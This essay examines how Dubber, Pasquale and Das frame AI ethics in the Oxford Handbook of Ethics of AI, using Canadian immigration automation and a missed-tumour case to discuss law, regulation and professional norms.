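# How Markus Dubber and His Co-editors Define AI Ethics in the Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI

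## The handbook, its editors and their preface

AI ethics is the study of what people ought to do when they make and use artificial intelligence (AI), how AI systems ought to behave, and how people ought to treat them. *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* is an 896-page reference work on the subject, published by Oxford University Press in July 2020. Its 44 chapters, written by 59 authors, cover topics from transparency in computer systems to whether a sentient machine would be a person.

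The editors are two law professors, Markus Dubber and Frank Pasquale, and a neurosurgeon, Sunit Das. None of them contributed a chapter. They give their joint account of the field in a preface of little more than a thousand words, without a one-sentence definition of AI ethics. Instead, they frame the field by describing what it is about, which questions are central to it, and who is competent to answer them. They call their approach contextual. They want people to study AI ethics alongside law, policy and neighbouring technologies, drawing on many disciplines and considering everyone who makes, sells, uses or oversees AI.

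### The three editors

Dubber teaches at the University of Toronto and mainly studies the theory and history of criminal law and how it differs between countries. According to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law's *Markus Dubber* page, he has written or edited over twenty books, including *The Police Power* (2005) and *The Dual Penal State* (2018). Before this handbook, he had co-edited three Oxford handbooks on criminal law and legal history. From 2016 to 2022 he directed the university's Centre for Ethics, an interdisciplinary institute, where he founded the Ethics of AI Lab.

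Pasquale's background is in technology law. According to Oxford University Press Canada, his book *The Black Box Society* (2015) set out a social theory of reputation, search and finance and proposed reforms of the information economy. He was at the University of Maryland when the handbook appeared, and he published *New Laws of Robotics* the same year. He has since moved to Cornell, according to his biography on AUSPUBLAW, an Australian public law blog.

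Das operates on brain tumours at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto and studies them in the laboratory. He joined the Centre for Ethics in 2017, and Unity Health Toronto's *Sunit Das* page lists his interests there as AI in medicine, the professional identity of doctors, and the ethics of surgical innovation. He and Dubber both studied philosophy at Harvard. The project began with Dubber's impression that computer scientists could use some company, and none of the three editors is a computer scientist.

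### From a lecture series to a book

Dubber came across AI at a performance by his daughter's choir, where he ran into another parent, Ajay Agrawal, according to the university's news article *'The conscience of AI'* (Sorensen, 2017). Agrawal, a professor at the university's business school, had founded a programme for start-ups, many of which use AI. Dubber began going to the programme's events and got the sense that computer scientists were keen to discuss ethics but often lacked the background to place the questions "in some kind of context".

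In September 2017 Dubber opened the centre's autumn speaker series with "Ethics of AI in Context", a talk by Joe Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell. The topic was an old one in law and philosophy. In *Moral Responsibility, Blameworthiness, and Intention*, Halpern (2017) looked for formal definitions of those three notions. About 80 people came, more than double the usual audience, and Dubber turned the talk into a series. Das spoke on 17 October. According to the announcement for that talk, Centre for Ethics' *Ethics of AI* (2017), the place of medicine in society rests on questions of transparency, judgment and responsibility. The philosopher Mark Kingwell also spoke that autumn and later wrote the handbook's chapter on sentient AIs.

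The idea for a book followed in late 2017, as Dubber, Pasquale and Das recall in the online version of their *Editors' Preface* (2019). Its working title was *Handbook of Ethics of AI in Context*. By the summer of 2018, when they invited authors, they had dropped "in Context", though they insist that the "essentially contextual approach" stayed the same. The phrase remained in the names of the lecture series and a university course, and the handbook's online companion still uses "Ethics of AI in Context" as a heading for the preface.

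On 1 and 2 March 2019, nine of the authors met in Toronto to present work in progress. They included an economist, a literary scholar, a philosopher, an engineer, and Tom Slee of the software company SAP, who spoke about the incentives of private firms. All but Jason Jackson of MIT have chapters in the finished book. Jackson spoke on the political economy of AI; the book has no general chapter on that approach, although Nagla Rizk applies it to the Middle East. At the time, the Centre for Ethics expected about fifty authors and publication in early 2020.

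The editors signed the preface in August 2019. Oxford put the handbook online on 9 July 2020, according to its record for the *Index* (2020). The preface is about eleven months older than the book, so it is fairest to compare it with other writing on AI ethics from 2018 and 2019.

In *Centre for Ethics's Markus Dubber launches the 'Oxford Handbook'* (Zulak, 2020), Dubber said he liked Oxford handbooks for the chance "to define the canon of the field and also shape it". Students at the Centre for Ethics compiled a free annotated bibliography for the book. It had more than 800 entries at the launch and over 900 by June 2022, according to C4eJournal, the centre's online journal. A paperback followed in 2021 and a Chinese translation in 2024.

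### What is in the book

The five parts differ greatly in length. Part I, "Introduction and Overview", has three chapters. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson introduces AI as an applied discipline of science and engineering, Thomas Powers and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia examine the ethics of AI ethics, and Judith Donath discusses people's relationships with artificial entities. Part II, "Frameworks and Modes", has four chapters, each on something that might guide AI: human rights, the incentives of private companies, codes and standards, and professional norms.

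Part III, "Concepts and Issues", is the longest, with 14 chapters. Several concern qualities that people demand of AI systems, such as accountability and transparency. Others deal with race and gender, the future of work, consent, or sexuality. Some more speculative chapters are about whether an AI could hold moral rights, whether a sentient AI would be a person, and whether a human could merge with an AI.

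Part IV, "Perspectives and Approaches", has 13 chapters. Nine cover disciplines, from computer science and statistics to anthropology and design, and four cover regions: the Global South, East Asia, the Middle East and Europe. Part V, "Cases and Applications", has ten chapters, on transport, the military, medicine, education, work, smart cities and several areas of law. The handbook treats law as a field in which people apply AI, and gives it no chapter among the disciplines in Part IV. An earlier list of contents, which Oxford University Press Canada still displays, labels four of the ten chapters in Part V "Law".

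That earlier list also preserves the chapters' working titles, which can be compared with the final ones in the table of contents on Explore AI Ethics, a website about the field. The neutral title "Fairness and the Concept of 'Bias'" became "We're Missing a Moral Framework of Justice in Artificial Intelligence", and Bryson's "Introductory Overview" became an introductory overview "for Law and Regulation". It seems that the editors chose the topics and the authors felt free to redefine their own. The editors write that they wanted to leave room for this.

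### Which words are the editors' own

The book's many contributors express plenty of opinions that its editors may not share. Bryson's are the easiest to mistake for theirs, because her chapter comes first and describes the whole volume. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson (2020) writes, "In this Handbook, the focus is on the law." In the preface, the editors list legal approaches alongside regulatory, philosophical and policy ones without ranking them, so Bryson's sentence is good evidence only of how one contributor understood the project.

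The publisher's abstract is even more misleading, because much of its wording matches the openings of two chapters, yet it reads like the editors' own summary. Libraries reprint it, as in Max Planck Institute Luxembourg's *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020). Its definitions of AI and of ethics follow, nearly word for word, the first lines of *Perspectives on Ethics of AI* (Kuipers, 2020), the chapter on computer science. Its remark about the vague boundaries of "AI Ethics" closely follows the first sentence of *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna, 2019), the draft of the first chapter in Part II. Whoever compiled the abstract added that the vagueness is "at times exasperating".

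The borrowing matters because Yeung and colleagues and Kuipers each argue for a particular position in their chapters. Yeung and colleagues criticize AI ethics as vague, calling it "an empty vessel" that anyone, including the technology industry, can fill as they please, and they propose international human rights standards as the remedy. Kuipers regards ethics as a set of beliefs that a society passes on to its members so that they will cooperate to mutual benefit. The editors commit to neither view in the preface, so the abstract cannot serve as their definition of the field.

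A second description, on Oxford University Press Canada's page, follows the preface closely and even repeats its phrase about AI as a possible "form of consciousness with attendant rights and duties". But it is unsigned, and it adds worries that the preface lacks, including some about democratic decision-making and moral agency. Dubber's interviews show what he thought, including his doubts about regulation, but Pasquale and Das did not put their names to them.

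The preface exists in two versions, one that the editors posted online in 2019 and the printed *Editors' Preface* (2020), which has the same signatures and date. Apart from copy-editing, they differ in a single clause. Online, the editors hoped that the chapters would be catalysts for "shaping the debate", as opposed to "mere stocktaking exercises". In print, the chapters are catalysts for guiding the debate "in the months and years to come". The change barely affects the meaning, since in both versions the editors place the handbook "closer to the forward-facing than to the literature-reviewing end". Either version can therefore serve as a source for their views.

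In much of the preface, the editors explain what each part of the book is for. The paragraph on Part II consists mostly of five questions, which they leave to the contributors. The first is what distinguishes the ethics of AI from "law, policy, regulation, governance". The editors do not define these words, so a reader new to the field needs their ordinary meanings.

### Ethics, law, regulation, self-regulation and governance

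Kuipers gives the example of the stripe painted down the middle of a road. A driver stuck in slow traffic could gain by crossing it, but most drivers stay on their side and trust oncoming drivers to do the same.

Ethics concerns what the driver ought to do, and why. It includes questions that the written rules don't settle. For example, the driver may be within every legal limit but too tired to drive, or may have a passenger who urgently needs a hospital. An ethical answer can be right even if nobody enforces it. Philosophers call such questions normative, meaning that they concern what ought to be done rather than what is the case.

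Law consists of rules that a state makes and its courts apply. If a traffic act forbids crossing a solid line, a driver who crosses it owes a fine, whatever she thinks of the rule.

Regulation here means the continuing work of setting detailed standards and checking that people meet them, though some writers use the word more loosely for any deliberate attempt to control behaviour. A public agency usually does this work, using powers granted by statute. In road transport, for example, the agency decides how well brakes must work and who may hold a licence, and it can inspect a lorry before anyone has crashed. Bryson points out that all commercial activity, including AI, already takes place within some regulatory framework.

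Self-regulation means rules that a company or an industry writes and enforces for itself. A haulage firm, for example, might dismiss drivers who overtake on two-lane roads, but it could drop that rule the next year when deliveries are running late. Yeung and colleagues describe self-regulation as the predominant approach to "ethical AI" at the time they wrote. They object that the industry's codes rest on the assumptions that technology companies can work out suitable norms and that the public can trust them to comply. They found almost no discussion of enforcement. Their chapter's subtitle, "An End to Ethics Washing", uses a common term for adopting ethical language or codes to look responsible while avoiding binding rules.

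Governance is the widest of the five terms. Road governance includes the traffic act, the agency, the haulage firm's rule, insurance premiums, driving lessons, and the concrete barrier that physically stops drivers from crossing the line. Similarly, AI governance covers all the means, legal and other, by which people steer the development and use of AI.

Real arrangements often mix these. Suppose a doctor's patient has begun to have seizures and still drives to work. The doctor owes the patient confidentiality but also has a duty to everyone else on the road. Weighing the two is a matter of professional ethics, the duties and standards of judgment that bind members of a profession. In many countries the medical profession disciplines its own members, which is self-regulation, but a statute gives it the power to do so. The editors have this sort of case in mind when they ask, in the last of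 their five questions, about the "(self-)regulation of professional ethics".

Writers on AI differ in how they separate ethics from law, human rights and policy. Kuipers uses "social norm" for everything from laws to table manners, because he is interested in their shared role in helping people cooperate. Chatham House, the London policy institute, treats ethics and human rights as distinct disciplines and holds that neither can replace the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives "AI policy" a less central role, while acknowledging that it is often called ethics. Dubber, Pasquale and Das, by contrast, gave legal and institutional questions their own part of the book, directly after the introduction.

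## What the editors mean by studying AI ethics in context

In the *Editors' Preface*, Dubber, Pasquale and Das call their approach contextual "in four senses", which concern other kinds of normative analysis, related technologies, other disciplines and the people involved in AI. They do not argue for any of these at length, and they name only one of the narrower views they want to avoid, so readers have to infer the others.

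### The four contexts

The editors place ethics beside "other modes of normative analysis, including legal, regulatory, philosophical, and policy approaches". On their approach, someone who asks whether a hospital ought to use a diagnostic program should also ask who would be liable for its mistakes, which agency has to approve it, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. A narrower view would let ethicists settle on the right values for AI by themselves and leave others to turn them into rules. Oddly, the editors count philosophy among the *other* approaches, though most philosophers regard ethics as a branch of philosophy. They seem to use "ethics" more widely, to mean anyone's reflection on what people should do with AI.

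The editors name machine learning (programs that find patterns in examples), Big Data (the analysis of very large collections of records) and robotics as related technologies. These connections count against treating AI as unprecedented. People worried about what an insurer may infer from a customer's records before they worried about AI, and data ethics and information ethics grew out of such concerns. The editors leave open whether AI ethics is a new kind of inquiry, a form of applied ethics, or "traditional ethics in AI terms". Dubber told Sorensen in 2017 that people "rediscover the same questions", but told Zulak in 2020 that each new technical development brings "some new ethical issue". The two remarks are compatible if the questions are old and only the situations are new. In *The Ethics of the Ethics of AI*, the handbook's second chapter, Thomas Powers and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia go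 further and argue that the common approaches of applied ethics are unlikely to be enough, mainly because AI is transforming science, engineering and culture.

On disciplines, the editors want to broaden the conversation "beyond computer science and related fields" to the social sciences, the humanities and professions such as law and medicine. They call the handbook "interdisciplinary from the ground up", which suggests that these other fields should help choose the questions rather than comment after engineers have chosen them. The University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics has since adopted all four contexts as the approach of its Ethics of AI Lab and singles out the humanities as crucial.

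The editors also invite critical analysis of everyone in what they call the "artificial intelligence complex", from production through sale to use. Their examples include venture capitalists, self-regulating professionals, government officials and the general public. This scope is broader than the machine and its programmers. For example, a well-known puzzle is whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passengers to spare a crowd of pedestrians. The editors' approach would add questions about who financed the car, who allowed it onto public roads and who profits from it.

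The preface presents these participants as people for scholars to analyse, which doesn't imply that they get a say in the analysis. Dubber took a more open approach to his speaker series. "I just opened it up to anyone who wants to talk about it," he told Sorensen.

### A broad notion of AI

The editors describe an "inclusive and flexible conception" of AI rather than defining it. This conception covers limits on particular uses of machine learning, the possibility that an AI is conscious and has rights, and the basic concepts needed to understand any task that requires intelligence, human or artificial. The last topic includes a good deal of psychology and philosophy of mind, even where no computer is involved.

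The advantage is that no definition excludes questions in advance. Limiting AI to the machine learning that companies already sell would have excluded Mark Kingwell's chapter on sentient AIs, while limiting it to machines that match human intelligence would have excluded most of the chapters on present-day harms. The disadvantage is that two contributors can both write about "AI" and share almost no subject matter. Joshua Kroll's chapter on accountability even touches on a computerized lottery, according to the handbook's *Index*, though a lottery needs no intelligence.

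Handbooks, the editors write, ideally combine "stock-taking and genre-defining", and they leaned towards defining because the field was so new. They asked for original, forward-looking essays, each with about ten titles for further reading. *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* (2023), in which philosophers cover 37 topics, is closer to the usual pattern, since each chapter is meant to survey its topic and engage with the most notable work. That kind of handbook is probably better for a newcomer who wants to know what most scholars think.

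But the editors' choice suits their contextual approach. Someone shaping a field can add members to it rather than take its membership more or less as given, as a reviewer must. Dubber told Zulak that he liked being able to include scholars people had perhaps not thought of as central.

### Automated decisions in Canadian immigration

A case from Dubber's own centre makes the four contexts easier to judge. In autumn 2018 he arranged a last-minute "flash event" on the use of AI in Canada's immigration system, according to U of T News' *U of T's Centre for Ethics speeds ahead*. The speaker, Petra Molnar, a lawyer and researcher at the university's International Human Rights Program, later wrote the handbook's chapter on migration. In the list of working titles, which also appears on a German bookseller's page for the paperback *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2021), that chapter is "Law: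 Immigration & Refugee Law". The final title, "AI and Migration Management", no longer assigns the topic to one discipline.

Molnar's talk followed the release of *Bots at the Gate* (Gill and Molnar 2018), a report she had written with Lex Gill. The report explained that Canada had been experimenting with automated decisions in immigration since at least 2014. Canada seemed set to extend them to matters such as whether a marriage is "genuine" or a person is a "risk".

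The immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has since explained that it began using its tools in 2018 on visitor visa applications from China and India. A machine learning model finds patterns in officers' past decisions, which the department uses to design "if-then" rules. The rules sort new applications and automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward ones. Officers assess the rest. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that this automation has assessed more than seven million applications. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, stresses that no tool can refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

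Suppose someone facing removal from Canada asks to stay on humanitarian grounds. In an article for Policy Options, Molnar reported that in 2018 the government had asked private companies about an "Artificial Intelligence Solution" that would cover such requests, which are often a last resort for people fleeing violence. An ethical analysis might conclude that the applicant deserves a careful hearing. A legal analysis adds what she can demand, such as an impartial decision-maker and a chance to appeal. But Molnar found it unclear how courts would apply procedural fairness to an automated decision, and judges were still struggling with this years later, according to the Canadian law thesis *Fair process* (2025). Regulation and policy add other remedies. Gill and Molnar called for a binding government-wide standard, an independent oversight body and a public method for deciding which procedures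 are suitable for automation.

The context of related technologies matters here because IRCC's defence depends partly on what counts as AI. IRCC says that Chinook, a program that displays an applicant's information in a convenient format for officers, does not use AI and makes no recommendations. If AI ethics covered only what IRCC counts as AI, it would overlook Chinook. Yet how a program lays out a file can affect what an officer notices, and *Revisiting 'who gets in'* investigates how Chinook and similar systems influence officers' discretion. In Forced Migration Review's *New technologies in migration*, Molnar treats AI, machine learning, automated decision-making and predictive analytics as "overlapping terms" for technologies that augment or replace human decision-makers. Molnar's approach is a better starting point than IRCC's classification because applicants have the same interest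 in a fair decision whether or not a program counts as AI.

Other disciplines help to show what might be wrong with a system that works as its designers intended. A computer scientist can measure how closely a model reproduces officers' past decisions. But if those decisions were biased, a more accurate model will reproduce the bias more closely, and recognizing that bias takes some knowledge of immigration law and its history. Molnar also asks whether an AI lie detector piloted at European borders could allow for the effects of trauma on an asylum seeker's memory, or for cultural differences in how people communicate. Psychologists and anthropologists are better placed to answer that than the people who built the detector.

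Considering all the participants means including the companies. In her slides for *A Human Rights Analysis of Automated Decision Making*, Molnar warns that a government without enough technical staff may rely too heavily on private suppliers. She later objected in Daily Hive that undisclosed contracts make it almost impossible for applicants and their lawyers to find out how the tools reach their results. However, the people with most at stake fit poorly into the editors' list of participants. A refugee who applies from abroad does not make, sell or buy the software, and she does not belong to the Canadian public. The editors' "all" presumably includes her, but Molnar goes further, arguing in Forced Migration Review that displaced people should be "at the centre of discussions" about whether to use such technology at all.

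In this case the four contexts work well as a checklist, since each reveals something that a study of the algorithm alone would miss, but using them doesn't settle what to conclude. Gill and Molnar put human rights first, and on that basis concluded that the government should freeze new systems until the existing ones comply with a binding standard. Molnar's chapter also seems to put human rights first, since the handbook's *Index* lists the chapter's discussions of liberty, equality, privacy and fair process one after another. The editors, by contrast, give no context priority over the others.

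### Dubber's argument for including every discipline

In his interview with Zulak, Dubber gave a reason for involving so many fields. "AI now touches every aspect of everything we do," he said, so "all disciplines should be part of this conversation." The argument also needs the premise that no single discipline studies every part of life. Given that premise, scholars need every discipline to understand how AI affects all of life.

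The claim that AI touches everything was an exaggeration in 2020, but this does little harm to the argument, which only requires that AI affect more of life than one discipline can study. A bigger problem is that the same reasoning applies to electricity, and few people think the ethics of electricity needs literary scholars. Dubber had given a better reason in 2017. With AI, he told Sorensen, "You are trying to recreate human judgment." If a machine takes over decisions that doctors, teachers or visa officers used to make, then people who know what good judgment looks like in those jobs should help assess the machine. This reason doesn't apply to electricity, which doesn't take over such decisions. But it mainly supports including the fields whose judgments AI takes over, rather than all disciplines.

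A philosopher might dispute the added premise, since moral philosophy is not confined to one part of life. *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, written by philosophers, covers subjects from online shaming to medical AI. Perhaps other disciplines should supply the facts and leave the ethics to philosophers, but facts and values are often hard to separate. A programmer may treat "genuine marriage" as just a category for the model to predict, while someone who has studied marriage customs may know that the officers' idea of a genuine marriage already favours some couples over others. A philosopher who receives only the category and the error rate wouldn't know to question the category.

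Even if both premises are true, they don't show that every discipline has something useful to add. The University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics is more careful on its page about the lab, where it welcomes any discipline "that can shed light on the complex nature of the challenge". This means nobody should exclude a field in advance, but each field has to prove useful. This claim is weaker than Dubber's, but it is much easier to defend and is enough for the handbook's approach.

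Dubber also told Zulak, "You don't need a degree in ethics to have an ethical view of anything." That is true, but someone who doesn't know how the visa system sorts applications could easily object to the wrong part of it. The remark is also slightly at odds with a book by 59 experts. Dubber's answer is that the experts show readers a range of important perspectives, and that it is then "up to each one of us" to decide what role AI should play.

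In *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, Mühlhoff (2025) is also wary of leaving critical judgment to recognized authorities, and wants a concept of AI that "inspires new voices to speak up". But he is more specific than Dubber about what the field needs, calling for an alliance with social philosophy and critical theories.

### Which disciplines the book includes

In Part IV, the editors set out to "illustrate" and "expand" the range of disciplines. The part's nine chapters on disciplines cover computer science, engineering, cognitive science, economics, statistics, the humanities, philosophy, anthropology and design, according to the table of contents on Explore AI Ethics.

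This range extends well beyond computer science, as the editors promised, but falls far short of every discipline. Sociology, political science and history have no chapters of their own. Of the three professions that the editors name in the preface, only engineering has a chapter in Part IV. Medicine and law appear in Part V, which is surprising for law because two of the editors are law professors. None of the four regional chapters covers North America, perhaps because so many of the other chapters already draw on American examples. The editors do call Part IV "a selection", so these gaps are more at odds with Dubber's phrase "all disciplines" than with the preface.

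### Objections to the approach

One objection is that a field this broad has no boundaries. If AI ethics includes investors, lotteries and the nature of intelligence, it is hard to say what it excludes, and someone planning a course or a research budget gets little help. The editors' best reply is that the field was too new for fixed boundaries. They had asked contributors to Part I to compare AI ethics with neighbouring fields and to distinguish its parts, but only "to the extent a taxonomy of this sort proves illuminating". This is a good reason not to draw a boundary in 2019, and the Chinook example shows how a premature one could do harm. But it doesn't help readers set priorities, and it is possible to identify a field's most important questions without fixing its boundaries.

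The book may also not be interdisciplinary in the strict sense. Interdisciplinary work combines the methods of several disciplines on a shared question, while multidisciplinary work places their results side by side. The editors describe the chapters as "lively, freestanding essays", and Part IV mostly gives each discipline its own chapter, which looks multidisciplinary. They could reply that they meant the essays to work "individually and collectively", and that some chapters do combine methods. For example, a chapter by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, the computer scientist Andrew Howes and the behavioural economist Ganna Pogrebna connects human rights with software engineering techniques such as requirements analysis and penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The objection applies to much of Part IV, but less to the book as a whole.

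The hardest problem is deciding what to do when the disciplines disagree. An economist might favour automated visa decisions because they shorten the wait for nearly everyone, while a lawyer might oppose them because a few applicants would lose a fair hearing. Gill and Molnar write, in the International Human Rights Program's excerpts from their report, that those responsible for human lives "should not pursue efficiency at the expense of fairness". The editors ask in the preface who should generate ethical norms, but they leave the answer to their contributors.

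Dubber replied, according to U of T News, that his centre tries to help people understand the questions and does not propose to provide answers. He told Sorensen that each person is finally left with "your attempt to do the right thing". A doctor or an engineer can act on that advice because each has her own decisions to make. The advice is much less useful to a government with millions of visa applications, which needs one procedure for all of them and someone with the authority to choose it.

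## What place the editors give to law

A government usually adopts such a procedure by passing a law or making rules under one, so officials have reason to ask what the editors think law can do. In the *Editors' Preface*, where law is only one mode of normative analysis among several, they approach its relation to ethics through the five questions that they leave open for Part II:

- What separates the ethics of AI from law, policy, regulation and governance?
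- How can ethics supply a basis for legal limits on AI and for guidance from regulators?
- How should an ethics of AI handle conflicts between the norms of private business and those of the public?
- Who should produce ethical norms, and how should they word them, spread them and put them into practice?
- What part should the regulation or self-regulation of professional ethics play, if its purpose is to define and enforce good judgment?

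The editors ask how ethics can support legal limits, which suggests they assume that people work out the ethics first and write the law afterwards. A human rights lawyer might instead start with existing law and look there for the ethical standards that AI should meet.

### Bryson's case for law

Bryson gives law a much larger place than the editors do. She had already written in her July 2019 draft that the handbook focuses on the law, in contrast to writing that treats AI as a thought experiment about human nature or moral obligation. That description of the contents is inaccurate, since Kingwell's chapter on sentient AIs is close to the kind of writing she had in mind. But she also gives an argument for why law matters so much.

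Bryson argues that law works mainly by dissuading people from wrongdoing, and only secondarily by compensating victims. Prison dissuades people because they dread isolation and the loss of years and status. A programmer can easily make a machine print "Don't put me in jail!", but cannot give it that dread. Bryson therefore thinks courts should punish the people who build an AI system or set it running. A company that could let its AI take the blame would have what Bryson calls "the ultimate shell company".

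Bryson also rejects the excuse that AI is too complicated for courts to examine. Auditors investigating a company check whether its employees followed proper procedures, without having to explain how the employees' brains work. Developers can likewise record how they designed, trained and tested a system, and she suggests that the law could treat a failure to take such care as negligence. She thinks legislators should change existing laws as little as possible and make developers build systems that comply with them.

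### Dubber and Pasquale on rules

Dubber was much more sceptical. In 2017 the University of Toronto's news service paraphrased him as saying that most rules for AI would be outdated long before they took effect and would probably be hard to apply to real problems. He preferred to rely on the judgment of the people who build and use AI, guided by "the idea of being a professional and the duties you owe others".

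His objection is strongest against detailed technical rules. If a regulation specifies how many layers a neural network may have, a new design can make it pointless within a year. But a lot of law is more general. A doctor's legal duty to take reasonable care has outlasted many generations of medical equipment, and courts that apply it assess the kind of professional judgment that Dubber values. So his preference for judgment over rules doesn't necessarily favor ethics over law.

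Pasquale worries that lawyers ask questions that are too narrow. In *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, a 2019 essay for the LPE Project, a blog on law and political economy, he distinguishes two waves of critics. The first wave tries to improve existing systems, for example by making them equally accurate for everyone. The second asks whether anyone should build or use them at all. Some researchers, for example, have tried to infer criminal tendencies from people's faces. A first-wave critic might object that their data are too limited, while Pasquale wants to ask whether they should be doing the research at all.

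The two groups can want opposite things. In a passage that Boing Boing's *Second wave Algorithmic Accountability* (2019) quotes, Pasquale imagines reformers adding more minority faces to a database so that facial recognition makes fewer mistakes about minorities. People who find the technology oppressive would resist this, because it makes the system better at tracking them. He still thought both waves shared the aim of making such systems more responsive to marginalized communities.

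Pasquale includes himself in the criticism. In *Odd Numbers*, published in Real Life, he admits he was "too focused on narrowly legalistic questions", citing a 2016 talk on how to reform Uber's system for rating and deactivating drivers. He had played down larger questions of political economy, meaning who holds economic power and how they use it.

Pasquale still favors rules, and in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) he proposes four. He addresses them to the people behind the machines, whereas Isaac Asimov's fictional laws bind the robots. AI should complement professionals rather than replace them. It should not pass itself off as human or intensify arms races, and it should always reveal who made it, who controls it and who owns it. Pasquale and Dubber both put great trust in professionals, but Pasquale wants rules to protect their place. His rules would also go out of date slowly. A ban on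 impersonating humans, for example, means the same thing however good the impersonation becomes.

### Who answers for a missed tumour?

Suppose a hospital uses a program to screen scans for cancer. The program marks a woman's scan as clear, and a radiologist glances at it and agrees. A year later she learns she has a tumour that was visible on the scan. Somebody owes her an explanation and perhaps compensation, and somebody should make sure the same mistake doesn't happen to the next patient.

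The radiologist is the easiest person to hold responsible, because the law already covers her. Claudia Haupt points out in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (2019) that legal rules exist to ensure that patients get reliable, comprehensive and accurate advice from doctors, but there are no such rules when an AI gives the advice. Haupt would start with the existing rules. That works well while a doctor signs every report, but less well once the hospital lets the program clear scans no doctor has seen.

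Professional ethics would add that the radiologist should have examined the scan properly, but it is unclear how much she could have known about the program's weaknesses. The philosopher Paula Boddington, who wrote the handbook's chapter on codes and standards, raised this problem in an interview published as *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington* (Davey, 2017). She said professional codes assume that professionals have adequate control over what they provide. An engineer whose building collapses can't plead ignorance, because she could have calculated the loads. But even the people who built a program may have no such way to work out why it passed a particular scan. Boddington advises them to at least be open about how much they know and what the risks are.

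The people who built the program are harder to hold to professional ethics, since programmers need no licence that a professional body could take away. In a summary, *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019), Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt, who wrote the handbook's chapter on professional norms, concede that such norms are "certainly not sufficient" for governing AI. But they are optimistic that norms developed from the bottom up could contribute to other ways of holding people accountable. A court might, for example, use developers' standards of good testing to decide whether a company had been careless.

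Sharma (2025) wants to go further and turn AI engineering into a proper profession. Another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, has suggested making software engineers liable for malpractice, but Sharma thinks this is too little unless they also have self-governing institutions and a change of culture. Dubber wanted AI builders to act on professional duties, but they had no profession to define or enforce those duties. This is a serious difficulty for him, and Sharma still had to argue for such a profession eight years after his interview.

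The company that sold the program had more control over it than the radiologist did, but also has more reason to avoid blame. Slee's *The Incompatible Incentives of Private Sector AI* (2019) describes how technology companies present failures as bugs that they will fix in the next version and that outsiders lack the authority and expertise to deal with. When ride requests vanished before Uber drivers could accept them, Uber blamed the network and promised a fix, although the lost requests could cost drivers their bonuses. A developer could describe a missed tumour in much the same way.

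Slee mainly argues that even a very accurate algorithm causes ethical problems, because people change their behaviour to get a better result from it. They have a strong incentive to do so when the change is easy to make and strongly affects a result they care about. The company using the algorithm then has to write further rules, which Slee calls guardrails, about what people may do. He thinks companies are bad at this because they can profit from behaviour that breaks their own rules. Airbnb presented itself as a community of people who occasionally shared their homes, but its systems did nothing to stop hosts from running several listings all year round. It expelled a thousand hosts in New York only when the city threatened restrictions.

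This argument applies less well to cancer screening than to Airbnb, since a patient can't change how her tumour looks on a scan. But her doctor might still try to influence the result. Slee mentions American doctors who bent insurers' rules to get their patients treated. If a program also used reported symptoms to decide who gets a biopsy, some doctors would probably exaggerate them. The hospital would then need a rule about honest reporting, and the company that sold the program would be a poor choice to write it.

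Codes and standards could limit the company's freedom. In her handbook chapter *Normative Modes* (2020), Boddington considers codes useful but limited and sometimes dangerous, and standards especially helpful for reaching technical goals. A standard could set the share of known tumours a program must find in testing, but not how many healthy women doctors should alarm to find one more tumour, because that depends on what people value. The University of Oxford's *Downsides of codes of ethics* also warns that codes may encourage people to "work to rule", doing no more than the letter requires.

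A voluntary code is even more dangerous if it persuades legislators that they needn't act. This is the main complaint behind the term "ethics washing", which critics such as Ben Wagner used before Yeung and colleagues adopted it. Yeung and colleagues accept that self-regulation sometimes works. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators policed one another effectively because they belonged to what Yeung and colleagues call a "community of shared fate". Technology firms have much less reason to restrain one another, since the first to market can win an advantage that lasts for years. Elettra Bietti's 2020 paper on the subject, which C4eJournal's *II. Frameworks & Modes* summarizes, rejects ethics washing but also objects to the overreaction of "ethics bashing", in which social scientists dismiss ethical argument as trivial.

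### The case for human rights law

Yeung and colleagues would make companies answer to a regulator, and would take the standards from international human rights law. They choose it because human rights rest on the equal dignity of every person, which many countries already recognize. They also argue that human rights are part of what makes a state a constitutional democracy, whereas most AI codes list principles that aren't based on any idea of the society they should protect.

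Human rights lawyers also have a method for settling conflicts, while the codes do not. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, a state may restrict free expression only for certain purposes, such as protecting health or the rights of others. The restriction must have a basis in law and go no further than necessary. Courts have applied this test for decades, so developers can consult their rulings. People who believe their rights have been violated can often bring a case.

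The resulting scheme has four principles. The first (design and deliberation) would require the developers of a high-risk system to consult the people it affects and to redesign it if the risk to their rights is too great. The second (assessment, testing and evaluation) would require developers to test the system before release and monitor it afterwards. If it missed a tumour, for example, they would have to review the program. The third (independent oversight, investigation and sanction) would give a public regulator the power to inspect systems and punish violations. The fourth (traceability, evidence and proof) would require developers to keep design records and logs that outside experts can audit.

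The chapter borrows much of this from safety regulation for offshore oil drilling. An operator must identify the major hazards, explain how it will control them and persuade the regulator that its plan is good enough. It also has a general duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable, so filling in the forms doesn't excuse a poor plan. The developer of the screening program would have to make a similar case to a regulator before any patient was at risk.

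This is the most complete answer in Part II to the missed tumour, because it gives someone a duty to prevent the mistake and someone else the power to check. But human rights law adds less to it than the regulator and the records do. An honest mistake in one diagnosis does not normally violate anyone's human rights, and a government could require the same testing and record-keeping under its medical safety laws. Compensation would also have to come from ordinary liability law, though the logs would help the patient prove her case. Human rights law would matter much more if the program missed more tumours in women of one ethnic group, since that could be unlawful discrimination.

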